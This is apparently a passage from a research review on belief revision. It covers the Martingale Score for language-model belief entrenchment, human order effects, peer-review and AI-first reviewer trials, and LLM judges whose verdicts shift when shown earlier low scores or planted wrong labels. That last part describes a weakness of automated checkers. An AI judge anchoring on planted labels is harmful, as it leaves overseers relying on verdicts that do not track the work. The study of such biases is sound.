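Before the retry test runs, the reviewer can work out how it might change her mind. With a 10% chance of a fault, the test will fail with probability 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.15. A failure would raise her estimate to 40%, and a pass would lower it to about 4.7%. On average, her later estimate is

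0.15 × 40% + 0.85 × 4.7% = 10%

which is where she started. This is the martingale property:

E[later belief | current belief] = current belief

The reviewer should expect her revisions to average zero. She may still know that her estimate will probably fall, as it will here in 85% of cases, as long as the less likely rise is large enough to balance the fall. If she expected her estimate to rise on average, she would already have a reason to raise it.

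He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, turn this into a test that does not require knowing the right answers. They collect many pairs of earlier and later beliefs and fit a straight line,

Δb = β₀ + β₁b + error

where b is the earlier belief and Δb is the revision. The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. The standard formula for a slope is

β₁ = Cov(Δb, b) / Var(b), with Cov(Δb, b) = E[Δb · b] − E[Δb] · E[b]

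If the martingale property holds, the average revision is zero at every value of b, so it is also zero overall: E[Δb] = 0. Multiplying the revisions by b keeps their average at zero at each value of b, so E[Δb · b] = 0 too. The covariance is therefore zero, and so is the slope.

When the slope is positive, high beliefs tend to rise further and low ones tend to fall further. He and colleagues call this belief entrenchment. A slope of 0.1 means that a belief of 90% rises by four percentage points more, on average, than a belief of 50%. When the slope is negative, beliefs tend to move back towards the middle.

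He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. The models forecast events from prediction sites, judged contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decided whether a conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. Another model read the reasoning and assigned a belief to each step. When the models reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups. It averaged 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper review and 0.103 for contested opinions. Telling the models to consider that they might be wrong lowered the overall average only from 0.075 to 0.072.

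When two copies of a model instead debated a forecasting question, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. But debate did not remove the pattern in paper review, where GPT-4o's scores were between 0.17 and 0.19.

The three negative scores are puzzling because they all came from paper review, where the model was given a prompt to argue only for its existing belief. If the slope simply measured stubbornness, those scores should have been among the highest.

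In forecasting, set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero were less accurate. He et al. measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. Step-by-step forecasts were slightly better than this baseline where the Martingale Score was zero, and worse where it was 0.04. This is a correlation across set-ups, so whatever makes a model a poor forecaster might also make it entrench its initial beliefs. The study did not establish the link for paper review, perhaps because acceptance decisions are noisy.

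### Other reasons for a slope

A slope can differ from zero even when every revision is correct. The simplest reason is poor calibration, meaning that the starting beliefs don't match how often the claims turn out to be true. A timid reviewer might give a 30% chance of a fault to changes that are faulty 10% of the time, and 70% to changes that are faulty 90% of the time. She later learns from the logs which changes were faulty and revises her estimates to match. Her 30% estimates fall by 20 points on average and her 70% estimates rise by 20, so the slope is 0.4/0.4 = 1. That looks like extreme entrenchment, but her only mistake was being too cautious at the start. An overconfident reviewer who revised the same way would have a negative slope.

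The martingale property guarantees a zero slope only if the starting beliefs match the real frequencies. *Calibrated Probability Forecast Sequences and Measure-Valued Martingales* (2026) formalizes this connection and shows how to use the revisions alone to test whether a series of forecasts is calibrated. A nonzero slope therefore shows that something is wrong with the series of beliefs as a whole. To find out whether the fault lies in the first estimates or the revisions, the company has to compare the first estimates with what eventually happened.

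Noisy measurement also produces a slope. If a judge's reading of a belief is too high by chance, the next reading will probably be lower, which looks like a retreat. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, show that for a perfectly rational agent the measured slope tends towards

−σ² / (Var(b) + σ²)

where σ² is the variance of the measurement error and Var(b) is the variance of the true beliefs. In their simulation, a rational agent got a score of −0.035. They corrected this by using the belief from one step earlier, b₋₁, whose error does not appear in the current revision:

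corrected score = Cov(Δb, b₋₁) / Cov(b, b₋₁)

This brought the rational agent's score to 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. Independent noise pushes the slope down, so it cannot explain the positive slopes that He and colleagues found. But the correction assumes that errors at different steps are unrelated, and their judge rated all the steps of a piece of reasoning together, so one misreading could have affected several ratings.

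The slope can also miss real faults. A judge that adds five points to every estimate has a predictable bias but a slope of zero, because the bias appears in β₀. A judge that never changes its estimate gets a perfect score, since every revision is zero. The Martingale Score should therefore always come with a check that the judge responds to evidence at all. Estimates can also drift without new evidence. *From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that when a small Llama model answered the same question repeatedly with its earlier answers in view, its average probabilities shifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

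### Models that move too far

Most of the revisions He and colleagues studied came from a model's own reasoning, without new evidence. Studies that supply fresh data tend to find the opposite fault. Akke and colleagues had five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, choose chemistry and biology experiments, and showed them the results. The slopes were negative at every step, even after the noise correction. Beliefs moved about three times as far on the first batch of results as on later ones.

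Igoe and colleagues found something similar when they measured each revision as the change in the model's log-odds and checked whether the hypothesis's actual log-odds of being true, estimated from outcomes, changed by as much. On average, models raised their probabilities after supporting results, lowered them after contrary ones and changed them little after inconclusive ones, but their revisions were larger than the outcomes justified. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol could often tell more likely hypotheses from less likely ones, yet their stated probabilities scored no better than always answering 50%. Training an open model to minimise its Brier score brought its revisions closer to the size the outcomes justified.

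General ability probably helps too. Imran and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that larger and more capable models updated more consistently with Bayes's rule, though they tested only models that had no training after pre-training.

### Patients who get worse or better

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (Zeng and Zhang, 2026) used hospital records to study how models revise risk estimates over time. The models estimated the risk that an intensive-care patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours, based on 6,580 snapshots from 2,000 patients, taken 6, 12, 18 or 24 hours after admission. In one experiment, the researchers kept the previous assessment fixed and altered the breathing measurements to show a slight, moderate or strong change. The main model, Qwen3-8B, responded as follows.

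| Strength of the change | Patient worsening | Patient improving |
|---|---|---|
| Slight | +16.4 points | −11.7 points |
| Moderate | +30.9 points | −18.7 points |
| Strong | +45.2 points | −25.6 points |

The estimates moved in the right direction in at least 97% of the worsening cases and 87% of the improving ones. Stronger evidence almost always produced a larger revision. Neutral information changed nothing, and repeated information moved the estimate by less than one point on average.

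The columns could be unequal even without a bias, because equally strong evidence can move an estimate further in one direction than the other. Starting from 10%, a likelihood ratio of 6 raises an estimate by 30 percentage points, while a ratio of 1/6 lowers it by only 8. Zeng and Zhang adjusted for this by dividing each revision by the largest revision possible in that direction. After the adjustment, the response to good news was larger for slight changes, but the response to bad news was still larger for moderate and strong ones.

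That adjustment does not match Bayes's rule either. When the estimated risk is low, evidence that lowers it should move it a larger share of the way to 0% than equally strong evidence that raises it moves it towards 100%. Under strong evidence, the model did the reverse even in the lowest of four risk bands, which is the best sign of a real imbalance. The imbalance would still be justified if a worsening measurement is stronger evidence about the need for a ventilator than an improving one of the same size, which the study did not measure.

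The clearer problem was the influence of the previous estimate. When the patient's measurements stayed the same, changing the supplied earlier risk estimate from 10% to 90% raised the new estimate by 26.2 points. All the snapshots fell within a day of admission, and the summary of the patient's current state covered the preceding 24 hours. The summary therefore already included the measurements behind any genuine earlier estimate, so giving that estimate much weight would have counted them twice.

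In ordinary use, seeing its previous assessment made the model's estimate less accurate in 46% of cases and more accurate in 30%. The average error grew by 3.6 points. All eight models in the study did worse on this measure, by 0.4 to 3.6 points. They were mostly small, with at most 32 billion parameters, and the main one was already poor at the task, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger systems. A model can therefore respond sensibly to each new measurement and still become less accurate, because the old estimate adds error.

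Zeng and Zhang tried telling the model to assess the current evidence first, and separately warned it that the earlier assessment might be wrong. Both prompts slightly weakened the old estimate's influence, but neither improved accuracy, and the warning reduced it. A stricter method compared estimates made with and without the earlier assessment. It kept the estimate made with it only if the patient's measurements had clearly changed in the same direction as the difference between the two estimates. Among the changes that affected accuracy, the share that were harmful fell from 60% to 47%, but the method kept the estimate made with the earlier assessment in only 5.6% of cases. Overall, it was no more accurate than ignoring the earlier assessment.

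### Answers that stay the same

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) found much less movement. In one of its tasks, a model has to name the group behind a cyberattack. The model receives 15 to 25 pieces of evidence over four to six turns and names one group after each turn. It can still see the earlier evidence and its own predictions. Eight models worked through 50 cases each, and in 78.5% of the 400 episodes, the model named the same group every time. Only seven episodes went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

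The models were right at the end of 79 episodes, which implies that they were right at the start of 74 and wrong at the start of 326. After seeing the later evidence, they corrected about 2% of their wrong first answers and abandoned about 3% of their right ones. Accuracy rose slightly for two models, from 40% to 44% for Gemini 3.8 Flash and from 24% to 30% for GPT-5.6 Luna, and did not change for the other six. Changing answers often did not indicate skill. The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 2B, changed its answer in 48% of its episodes and never found the right group.

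These results are compatible with the clinical ones, mainly because a probability can change a lot without changing the answer. A reviewer who has to choose the more likely of "faulty" and "sound" will say "sound" whether the probability of a fault is 10% or 40%. A model might go from 80% to 45% confidence in one hacking group and still name it, because no other group is more likely. Salimi and colleagues could not have seen such a shift, because they recorded only the group named. Zeng and Zhang recorded the probability but did not ask for a decision.

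The evidence also differed. Zeng and Zhang altered measurements so that they pointed clearly one way, whereas the cyberattack evidence arrived in its original order, and much of it may have fitted several groups. A patient's risk changes from hour to hour, so new measurements should often change the estimate. An attacker's identity is fixed, so a model that names the right group on the first turn should keep naming it.

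Salimi and colleagues conclude that the models anchor on their first explanation. The low correction rate is consistent with that, and keeping the earlier predictions in view may have contributed. But the models may have lacked the knowledge to identify the right group, in which case they would have failed however the evidence was presented. Showing other copies of the models all the evidence at once would help separate these two explanations, but the study did not make that comparison for this task.

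The payment company should record a probability alongside each verdict. The verdict could stay at "accept" while the chance of a fault rises from 10% to 40%, and after a rise that large, somebody should check the retry code again before it handles more payments.

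## Whether a first verdict biases human reviewers

Bayes's rule gives the same answer whatever order the evidence arrives in, but people's judgements often depend on the order. Psychologists call it a primacy effect when early evidence counts for too much, and a recency effect when late evidence does. A reviewer who anchors on a first verdict shows a kind of primacy, but many experiments in which people judge evidence piece by piece find recency instead.

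### The belief-adjustment model

Hogarth and Einhorn proposed an influential account of these effects in *Order Effects in Belief Updating* (1992). In their belief-adjustment model, a person holds a current belief and moves it part of the way towards each new piece of evidence. White, Pothos and Jarrett (2020), in *The cost of asking*, set out the version for estimates on a scale from 0 to 1:

Sₖ = Sₖ₋₁ + wₖ[s(xₖ) − Sₖ₋₁]

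Here Sₖ is the belief after the kth item, s(xₖ) is the belief that the item would support on its own, and wₖ is the item's weight, which depends on the current belief, Sₖ₋₁. In the simplest case, the weight equals Sₖ₋₁ when the item points lower than the current belief, and 1 − Sₖ₋₁ when it points higher. Negative evidence therefore lowers a reviewer's belief more when that belief is high.

Suppose a reviewer is 50% confident that the payment change is sound. The passing tests on their own would support 80%, and a colleague's doubts about lost replies would support 20%. If she sees the tests first and updates straight away, her confidence becomes

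0.5 + 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 0.65

The colleague's doubts then get a weight of 0.65, which brings her down to

0.65 + 0.65 × (0.2 − 0.65) ≈ 0.36

In the opposite order she falls to 0.35 and then climbs to 0.64. This is a recency effect, because whichever item came last wins.

In the model, if she reads everything before judging, she can start from the first item and adjust once for the rest. If she starts from the tests, at 0.8, and moves 30% of the way towards the second item, at 0.2, she ends at 0.8 + 0.3 × (0.2 − 0.8) = 0.62. With two items, any adjustment of less than half the distance gives the first item more weight than the second, which is a primacy effect.

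| How she judges | Tests, then doubts | Doubts, then tests | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 36% | 64% | Recency |
| Once, at the end | 62% | 38% | Primacy |

Hogarth and Einhorn predicted this pattern for short, simple tasks. In complex tasks, they expected recency whether people gave verdicts along the way or only at the end, because people who cannot keep all the evidence in mind update as they go.

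The evidence for recency in step-by-step judging is fairly good. Tubbs, Messier and Knechel ran four experiments for *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process*. Order made no significant difference when all the evidence pointed the same way. When the evidence was mixed, order affected step-by-step judgements in both experiments, but judgements made at the end in only one. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) also found recency with conflicting evidence. The effect was larger when the items were further apart, and it persisted after training.

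There is less support for the prediction that early evidence counts more when people judge only at the end. In *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, Qiao and Lagnado gave 159 people four pieces of prosecution evidence and four of defence evidence in a criminal case. Participants who judged after every piece put the probability of guilt at 67% when the prosecution came last and 48% when the defence did. Participants who judged only after each side's full set showed no significant order effect, so the verdict they gave after hearing one side did not noticeably bias their final one.

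In a second experiment, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole. The order effect disappeared again, which suggests that the recency effect depends on how people process the latest evidence, not just on its position.

Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and if not. Participants' step-by-step estimates of guilt were generally close to what Bayes's rule gives for those answers. Since the rule ignores order, the recency effect may have come from the answers, with the same testimony seeming stronger when it arrived late. Small errors at each step could also have added up.

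Giving a verdict can affect later judgements, even when they concern something else. White and colleagues tested this with opinion surveys of 868 people in 84 organisations. People rated the second of two contrasting items more extremely if they had rated the first than if they had only read it. The shift was away from the first rating. A reviewer who has just scored an excellent change may therefore be harsher on a poor one that follows.

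### A trial with peer reviewers

Liu and colleagues tested whether experts who have submitted a score revise it far enough when a correction arrives, which none of the experiments above shows. Their randomized trial included 108 researchers who had or were studying for a doctorate and had recently published in a field related to computer science. Each reviewed the same invented paper, about a tool that flags untrustworthy products in online shops, as though for a large AI conference.

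The paper's main result appeared only in an animated figure. The 54 people in the control group saw the animation, in which the tool raised a score from 2.21 to 2.63 on a five-point scale. The other 54 saw only the first frame, where the score rose to 2.23. After this second group submitted their reviews, the experimenter pretended to be surprised that they had not seen an animation, secretly replaced the figure and asked them to reload the page. They could then edit any part of their review.

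This odd procedure excluded several other reasons why the revised scores might have stayed low:

- In a real conference, a reviewer may find the authors' reply unconvincing. Here the correction was a plainly better number.
- Reviewers may mark authors down for having made a mistake, even after they fix it. A browser fault was nobody's mistake, or at least not the authors'.
- Replies usually address particular criticisms, so no control group can see exactly the same information. Here the corrected paper was identical to the one the control group read.
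- People who know that a study is about changing their minds may change them more readily. Participants believed that the study was about new kinds of media in papers, and nobody guessed its real purpose.

Reviewers gave an overall score from 1 to 10 and a score from 1 to 4 for how well the evidence supported the paper's conclusions. Liu and colleagues compared the groups using A, the probability that a randomly chosen control score is higher than a randomly chosen score from the other group, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means neither group's scores tend to be higher.

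| Comparison with the control group | Mean score | Control mean | A (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall, before correction | 5.52 | 6.04 | 0.59 (0.48–0.69) | 0.058 |
| Overall, after correction | 5.91 | 6.04 | 0.50 (0.40–0.61) | 0.61 |
| Evidence, before correction | 1.91 | 2.35 | 0.64 (0.54–0.73) | 0.010 |
| Evidence, after correction | 2.39 | 2.35 | 0.49 (0.38–0.59) | 0.61 |

The frozen figure lowered the scores, but after the correction they were close to the control group's. The trial therefore found no significant evidence of anchoring.

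The trial could easily have missed a moderate effect, though. The researchers planned for an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.25 points in the overall score, based on the spread of scores at a real conference. Scores in the trial varied more, and with that spread the standard formula for comparing two means gives a detectable difference of about 0.7 points. Even the conference's spread gives about 0.6, so the plan looks optimistic. The frozen figure had lowered the average overall score by only 0.52 points. If no reviewer had changed an overall score at all, the trial would have had only slightly better than an even chance of detecting this difference.

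The evidence scores are more informative. If nobody had revised them, A would have stayed at 0.64, which is outside the interval for the revised scores, so reviewers clearly responded to the correction on the point it concerned. A small amount of anchoring could still have gone unnoticed.

Nevertheless, only 15 of the 54 reviewers changed their overall score, nine by one point and six by two. Reviewers could give only whole numbers, and the better figure was worth about half a point on average, so many had no reason to change their score. Without a control group to show how many should have changed their scores, the number who did cannot establish anchoring.

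The same caution applies to complaints about real conferences. Liu and colleagues cite figures from NeurIPS 2016, where fewer than 10% of review scores changed after the authors replied. But reviewers joined the discussion for only about a third of the reviews, and some of the others may never have read the replies. Other replies may have been weak, or may have fixed a fault that the reviewer still held against the authors. Some reviewers may also have anchored on their first scores, but the low rate of change is consistent with all of these explanations.

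### Reviewers who see an AI's verdict first

In the peer-review trial, the first verdict was the reviewer's own. A company that uses automated judges also has to decide whether people should see the machine's verdict before forming their own.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 US doctors to use a customized version of GPT-4 either before or after making their own diagnosis. The doctors worked through cases based on real patients, and graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored their diagnoses, supporting evidence and proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the AI's opinion first averaged 85%. Those who saw it second averaged 75% before consulting it and 82% afterward.

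The three-point gap between the two orders was not statistically significant (p = 0.22), and the 95% interval ran from about 2 points in favour of AI second to 8 in favour of AI first. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which the researchers call clinically actionable decisions, the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher (p = 0.026). This was one of several secondary comparisons, so the result needs to be replicated before clinics base their workflow on it.

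The most likely reason for an AI-first advantage is that the AI was good at the task. It scored 87% on its own, so doctors who relied on it were mostly relying on better answers. In the AI-second group, the actionable score rose in 52 cases and fell in 12 after the doctors saw the AI's opinion, but the doctors still missed some of the available improvement.

The AI-second doctors may also have received worse advice. The AI was supposed to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, but those answers were already in its context. In a sample of cases, its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not seen any doctor's answers. The trial therefore cannot separate the effect of doctors keeping their first answers from the effect of the AI repeating those answers.

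*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026) tested radiologists with a less accurate AI, using mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. Either a commercial AI system or one of five radiologists read each set first and marked anything suspicious. Four other radiologists then reviewed the images with those marks in view. The researchers randomized both the source of the first reading and whether the second reader knew that source.

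The AI found about as many cancers as the first radiologists did but raised more false alarms, so its accuracy was 74.0%, compared with their average of 84.5%. Final decisions were correct in 80.8% of cases when the AI went first and 85.0% when a radiologist did. Sossavi and colleagues estimate that, at the cancer rate of an ordinary screening programme, starting with the AI instead of a radiologist would raise recalls for further tests from 168 to 208 per 1,000 women.

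Second readers were nevertheless more likely to reject the AI's mistakes than a human's. After the researchers accounted for whether the first reading was right, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high with an AI first reading as with a human one. The researchers interpret this as closer scrutiny of the AI, but its mistakes may also have been easier to spot. Radiologists dismissed 63% of its false alarms about benign macrocalcifications (large calcium deposits), but only 21% of those about benign masses.

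Second readers also corrected errors more often when they knew who or what had done the first reading (19.1% of cases) than when they did not (13.6%). Across both kinds of first reader, they corrected 213 of 446 wrong readings and made 68 of 1,314 right ones wrong. The review was clearly worthwhile, even though more than half of the wrong readings went uncorrected. Nobody reviewed the images without first marks, so the study cannot show how many of the remaining errors were due to anchoring. Some of those cases were probably just hard to read.

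Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *First Impressions*, asked 278 online participants with no special expertise to consider buying a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and garbage bags for a friend. After reading each product's description, participants saw either an AI summary of customer reviews or four of the reviews, and then the other. The summary and the reviews could each be positive or negative. Participants rated the product on a five-point scale at every stage.

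The AI summary moved people's attitudes in its direction by about 0.9 points when it came first and about 0.4 points when it came second. The reviews had much the same influence in either position, although that comparison was exploratory. When the two sources disagreed, people sided more with the reviews.

Wang and colleagues describe the result as anchoring on the first source, but part of it may be reasonable. A summary normally adds little for someone who has just read the reviews it summarizes, so it should count for less when it comes second. The study also measured how far each source moved the rating when it appeared, not whether final ratings depended on the order. The clearer problem is that people misjudged what had influenced them. They ranked the summary as more helpful than the reviews in 15.6% of cases, but it moved their ratings more in about 28%.

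Coding agents often summarise their own changes, and a reviewer will usually see the summary before the code. Wang et al.'s results give the payment company some reason to show the code first, so that the reviewer looks for faults herself before reading a favourable summary.

People also form verdicts about an AI system as a whole and carry them over to its next task. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 participants used a simulated assistant for grammar checking, travel planning and questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed within each task but differed between tasks. Participants revised their estimates of its accuracy in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes's rule required. Participants whose estimates were ten points higher at the end of one task started the next with estimates three to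 four points higher.

Some of that carry-over makes sense, since a system that is good at one task may well be good at another. Being slow to revise a judgment within a task is harder to defend. A reviewer who decided last year that a coding agent was careless may still distrust its changes after it has improved, or may keep trusting a once-reliable agent after it has got worse.

### Ratings that rise with experience

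A second verdict can differ from the first because the reviewer has changed. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema (2018) found that judges on a television dance contest gave higher scores over 20 seasons, and that university teachers gave higher grades as they repeated the same course. Because the dancers and students might have improved, O'Connor and Cheema also ran an experiment in which people rated short stories in random order over two weeks, and the ratings still rose.

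Their explanation is that judging gets easier with practice, and people mistake that ease for quality in what they're judging. This drift can hide anchoring or look like a response to evidence. If the payment company's reviewers give higher scores after seeing test results, some of the increase may come from a few more weeks of practice. The company can check by mixing unchanged old submissions into the queue, without their earlier scores, and seeing whether they also score higher than before.

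### When the order matters

A clear correction can overcome a first impression. The peer reviewers received an unmistakably better result and revised the relevant score. In the shopping experiment, the odds that people changed their rating after reading the customer reviews were about 2.6 times as high when the reviews contradicted the summary. But recency effects were larger with widely separated evidence, which suggests that a strong contrast can also push a judgement too far. Double charges in the payment logs should lead almost any reviewer to reverse an early "accept". A colleague's vague unease about the retry code is a harder case, and the peer-review trial did not test such vague corrections.

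Expertise gives only partial protection. The auditors showed recency despite their professional knowledge, and training did not remove the effect in the 1993 experiments. In the peer-review trial, each group had 41 reviewers who were at least fairly confident in their evaluation, and both sets averaged 6.00 after revision. Among the 13 less confident reviewers in each group, the revised average was 5.62, against 6.15 for the controls. These subgroups are far too small to establish that uncertain reviewers anchor more, but the idea is plausible enough to test, since someone who does not know how banks handle timeouts has little besides the first verdict to go on.

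Whether a first verdict's influence does harm depends on the verdict's accuracy. The doctors had an AI that outperformed them, and seeing its opinion first did not hurt their scores and may have improved them. The radiologists had an AI that was less accurate than their colleagues, and their final decisions were worse when its opinion came first. Both results would make sense if people give some weight to whatever they see first, regardless of its quality. They would make equal sense if the reviewers relied on the AI sensibly but had little way to tell which first opinions were wrong. GPT-4 is also much weaker than current models, so the AI's advantage over doctors may have grown since the trial. A company should measure its AI judge's accuracy on its own kind of work before deciding whether to show reviewers the verdict first.

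Commitment is the least settled factor. The peer reviewers revised scores they had already submitted, but they did so in a private meeting, without colleagues or authors present. Liu and colleagues suggest that reviewers might defend a position more stubbornly when others can see it. In *A large scale randomized controlled trial on herding in peer-review discussions*, Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2023) tested whether the first argument in a group discussion has too much influence on the outcome, and found no evidence that it does. But in an earlier experiment that Liu and colleagues cite, 47% of reviewers changed their scores after seeing scores from invented colleagues.

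Recording a judgement before seeing someone else's can therefore protect its independence, which is why some forensic laboratories use sequential unmasking. But the reviewer may then feel obliged to defend what she recorded. At the payment company, the whole team can see the first reviewer's approval under her name beside the code. Admitting a week later that the retry code was faulty is harder for her than changing a score was for an anonymous volunteer, so the trial's reassuring result may not apply to her.

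## Whether a first verdict biases automated judges

The bias from a first verdict is easier to study in automated judges than in people, because a model has no reputation to defend and researchers can give it the same output hundreds of times, with and without an earlier verdict in its context. In most of these experiments, the earlier verdict affects the later one. The direction of the effect varies, mainly because some experiments use earlier verdicts on the same output and others use verdicts on different outputs.

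### A low score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic and colleagues imitated a loop in which an AI system revises its work until a judge accepts it. They had GPT-5.2 write 20 texts, five each for summarization, code review, creative writing and factual questions, and kept those of moderate to good quality. Eight models then scored every text from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The texts never changed, but the prompt came in three versions:

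- no information about earlier rounds
- a note that the text was a revision
- the same note plus an attempt number from 1 to 4 and a previous score

The previous score was a random number below 4, because work that passed would have left the loop. The researchers ran each combination 100 times at each of four randomness settings and collected 185,271 valid scores. The table compares the third version of the prompt with the first.

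| Judge | Change in average score (95% interval) | Change in share accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 (−1.14 to −0.25) | −22 points |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 (−0.46 to −0.36) | −14 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 (−0.33 to −0.22) | −4 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 (−0.30 to −0.21) | −3 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 (−0.32 to −0.15) | −9 points |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 (−0.13 to just below 0) | −6 points |
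| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 (−0.05 to just below 0) | no clear change |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 (−0.05 to 0.04) | no clear change |

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw a low previous score. Even a small drop can matter when texts must reach a pass mark. Gemma's average score fell by only 0.07 points, but its acceptance rate fell by 6 percentage points because many of its scores were close to the pass mark.

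The intervals reflect the number of texts, not the number of scores. The average shift was small for code review (−0.05, against −0.28 to −0.34 for the other kinds of task), but there were only five code-review tasks, so this is weak reassurance for the payment company.

A text that would score close to 5 has more room to fall than to rise, which might explain some of the drop. To check this, the researchers looked at 60 combinations of model and text whose scores averaged between 3 and 4.5 without any metadata. Scores still fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points. The experiment can't show whether a high previous score would raise the new one, because every previous score was below the pass mark.

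On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's average score was 5.00 with no metadata, 4.80 with the revision note and 4.36 with a previous score. The probability that its score began with a 5 fell from 93% to almost zero, and the probability that it began with a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100%. These probabilities were practically the same whether the previous score was 1.0, 2.0, 3.0 or 3.9. A judge that simply averaged the old score with its own opinion would have scored the text much lower after a 1.0 than after a 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues call GPT-4.1's response threshold-like, because the presence of the metadata mattered far more than the size of the number.

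They found a weaker version of the pattern in the smallest Llama model and almost no reaction in the two larger ones. The pattern does not seem to hold generally for GPT-4.1 either. On a summary used in a different test, GPT-4.1's new score rose by 0.27 for each extra point in the old one, so an old score of 1.0 instead of 3.9 lowered the new score by nearly 0.8 points.

### Whether the old score deserved some weight

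The judges had no way of knowing that the previous scores were random, so giving them some weight was not irrational in itself.

However, the prompt presented the text as a revision, so the previous score described an earlier draft and was weak evidence about the current text, which the judge could read for itself. A judge that used the score sensibly should also have reacted more strongly to a 1.0 than to a 3.9, but GPT-4.1 did not do so on the creative-writing text.

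It is also unclear how much of the shift came from the score. The third version of the prompt added an attempt number, which could lower a judge's expectations even without a score, because a text on its fourth attempt has presumably failed three times. Isolating the score's effect would require a prompt with the same layout but an irrelevant number in place of the score, which the researchers did not test.

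A second experiment shows the harm more clearly because the right answers were known. It used 441 items from a system that checks messaging campaigns, and a person had labelled each item compliant, drifting or prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong and 219 right, and GPT-4.1 rechecked them.

GPT-4.1 found the right label for 21.6% of the 222 items the classifier had mislabeled when it saw no metadata, and for 23.0% when a note called the case a revision. When it also saw the classifier's wrong label, it corrected 11.3%. For the other 219 items, the researchers planted a wrong label. GPT-4.1 judged 167 of these correctly when it couldn't see the planted label, but switched to that label on 17 of them (10.2%) when it could. Random flipping probably explains little of this, since the total number of verdicts that matched the planted label rose from 25 to 41.

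These results show that wrong labels reduce accuracy, but not that showing all the old labels would. GPT-4.1 corrected 23 fewer of the classifier's 222 errors when it saw the wrong labels. The researchers never showed it the correct labels that the classifier had given to the other 219 items. GPT-4.1 misjudged 52 of those items without a label, so if the correct labels had prevented more than 23 of these mistakes, showing every old label would have raised total accuracy. Even then, GPT-4.1 would have caught fewer of the classifier's errors, and catching them is usually the reason for running a second check.

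### Step-by-step reasoning and warnings

Kapetanovic and colleagues tried two changes to GPT-4.1's instructions. In one, they told it to analyse each criterion separately before scoring. In the other, they warned it to disregard earlier scores, attempt numbers and revision notes.

| Instructions | Score shift on one summary | Errors corrected, old label hidden | Errors corrected, old label visible | Right verdicts that became the planted label |
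|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | −0.43 | 21.6% | 11.3% | 10.2% |
| Step by step | −0.63 | 36.9% | 22.5% | 13.4% |
| Warning | −0.46 | 29.7% | 22.5% | 4.3% |

Step-by-step reasoning did not remove the effect in either setting. It made the shift on the summary larger. On the compliance errors, it led to more corrections overall, but showing the wrong label still reduced the number of corrections by more than a third. Reasoning also made GPT-4.1 less accurate on the items the classifier had originally got right, even with no label shown (68%, against 76% without reasoning).

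With the warning, the size of the old score stopped mattering on the summary, but the total drop was as large as before. In the compliance test, GPT-4.1 judged 74.4% of the 219 items correctly both with and without the planted label, though the uncertainty on that difference is about five points either way. The warning helped in one setting, with one model. A similar warning made risk estimates less accurate in Zeng and Zhang's hospital study. Where the workflow allows it, leaving out the old score is more dependable than asking the judge to ignore it.

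### A model's own earlier answer

When a model sees the same question again, its own first answer gives it no new information, so any extra confidence it gains from seeing that answer is unjustified. It is unclear whether Kapetanovic et al.'s judges were right to trust the old scores, but that doubt does not arise here.

Kumaran and colleagues tested this mainly with Gemma 3 12B, which had to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. It was then asked again, with its first answer either visible or replaced by "xx". The second prompt could also contain advice attributed to another model, with a stated accuracy from 50% (chance) to 100%. The researchers invented this adviser and chose what it recommended. They measured confidence from the probabilities Gemma assigned to the two options, after adjusting these to match how often it was right.

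Averaged over all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 13.1% of cases when the first answer was visible and 32.5% when it was hidden. With opposing advice, the rates were 39% and 85%. With no advice, Gemma never changed a visible first answer, and its confidence was 21 points too high on average. When the first answer was hidden, its confidence without advice was almost exactly right. The effect of showing the first answer resembles the entrenchment that the Martingale Score measures in a model's reasoning.

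In an easier task, Gemma had to say which of two numbers was even, and the researchers sometimes replaced its first answer with the wrong one. Gemma abandoned the wrong answer in 74.5% of cases and its real answer in 8.8%, so it was not just copying the answer it was shown. But it kept a plainly wrong answer about a quarter of the time because the conversation presented that answer as its own.

Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma's response to advice with that of an ideal Bayesian observer. If the observer has confidence p in its first answer and an adviser with accuracy a recommends the other option, its new confidence in the first answer should be

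p(1 − a) / [p(1 − a) + (1 − p)a]

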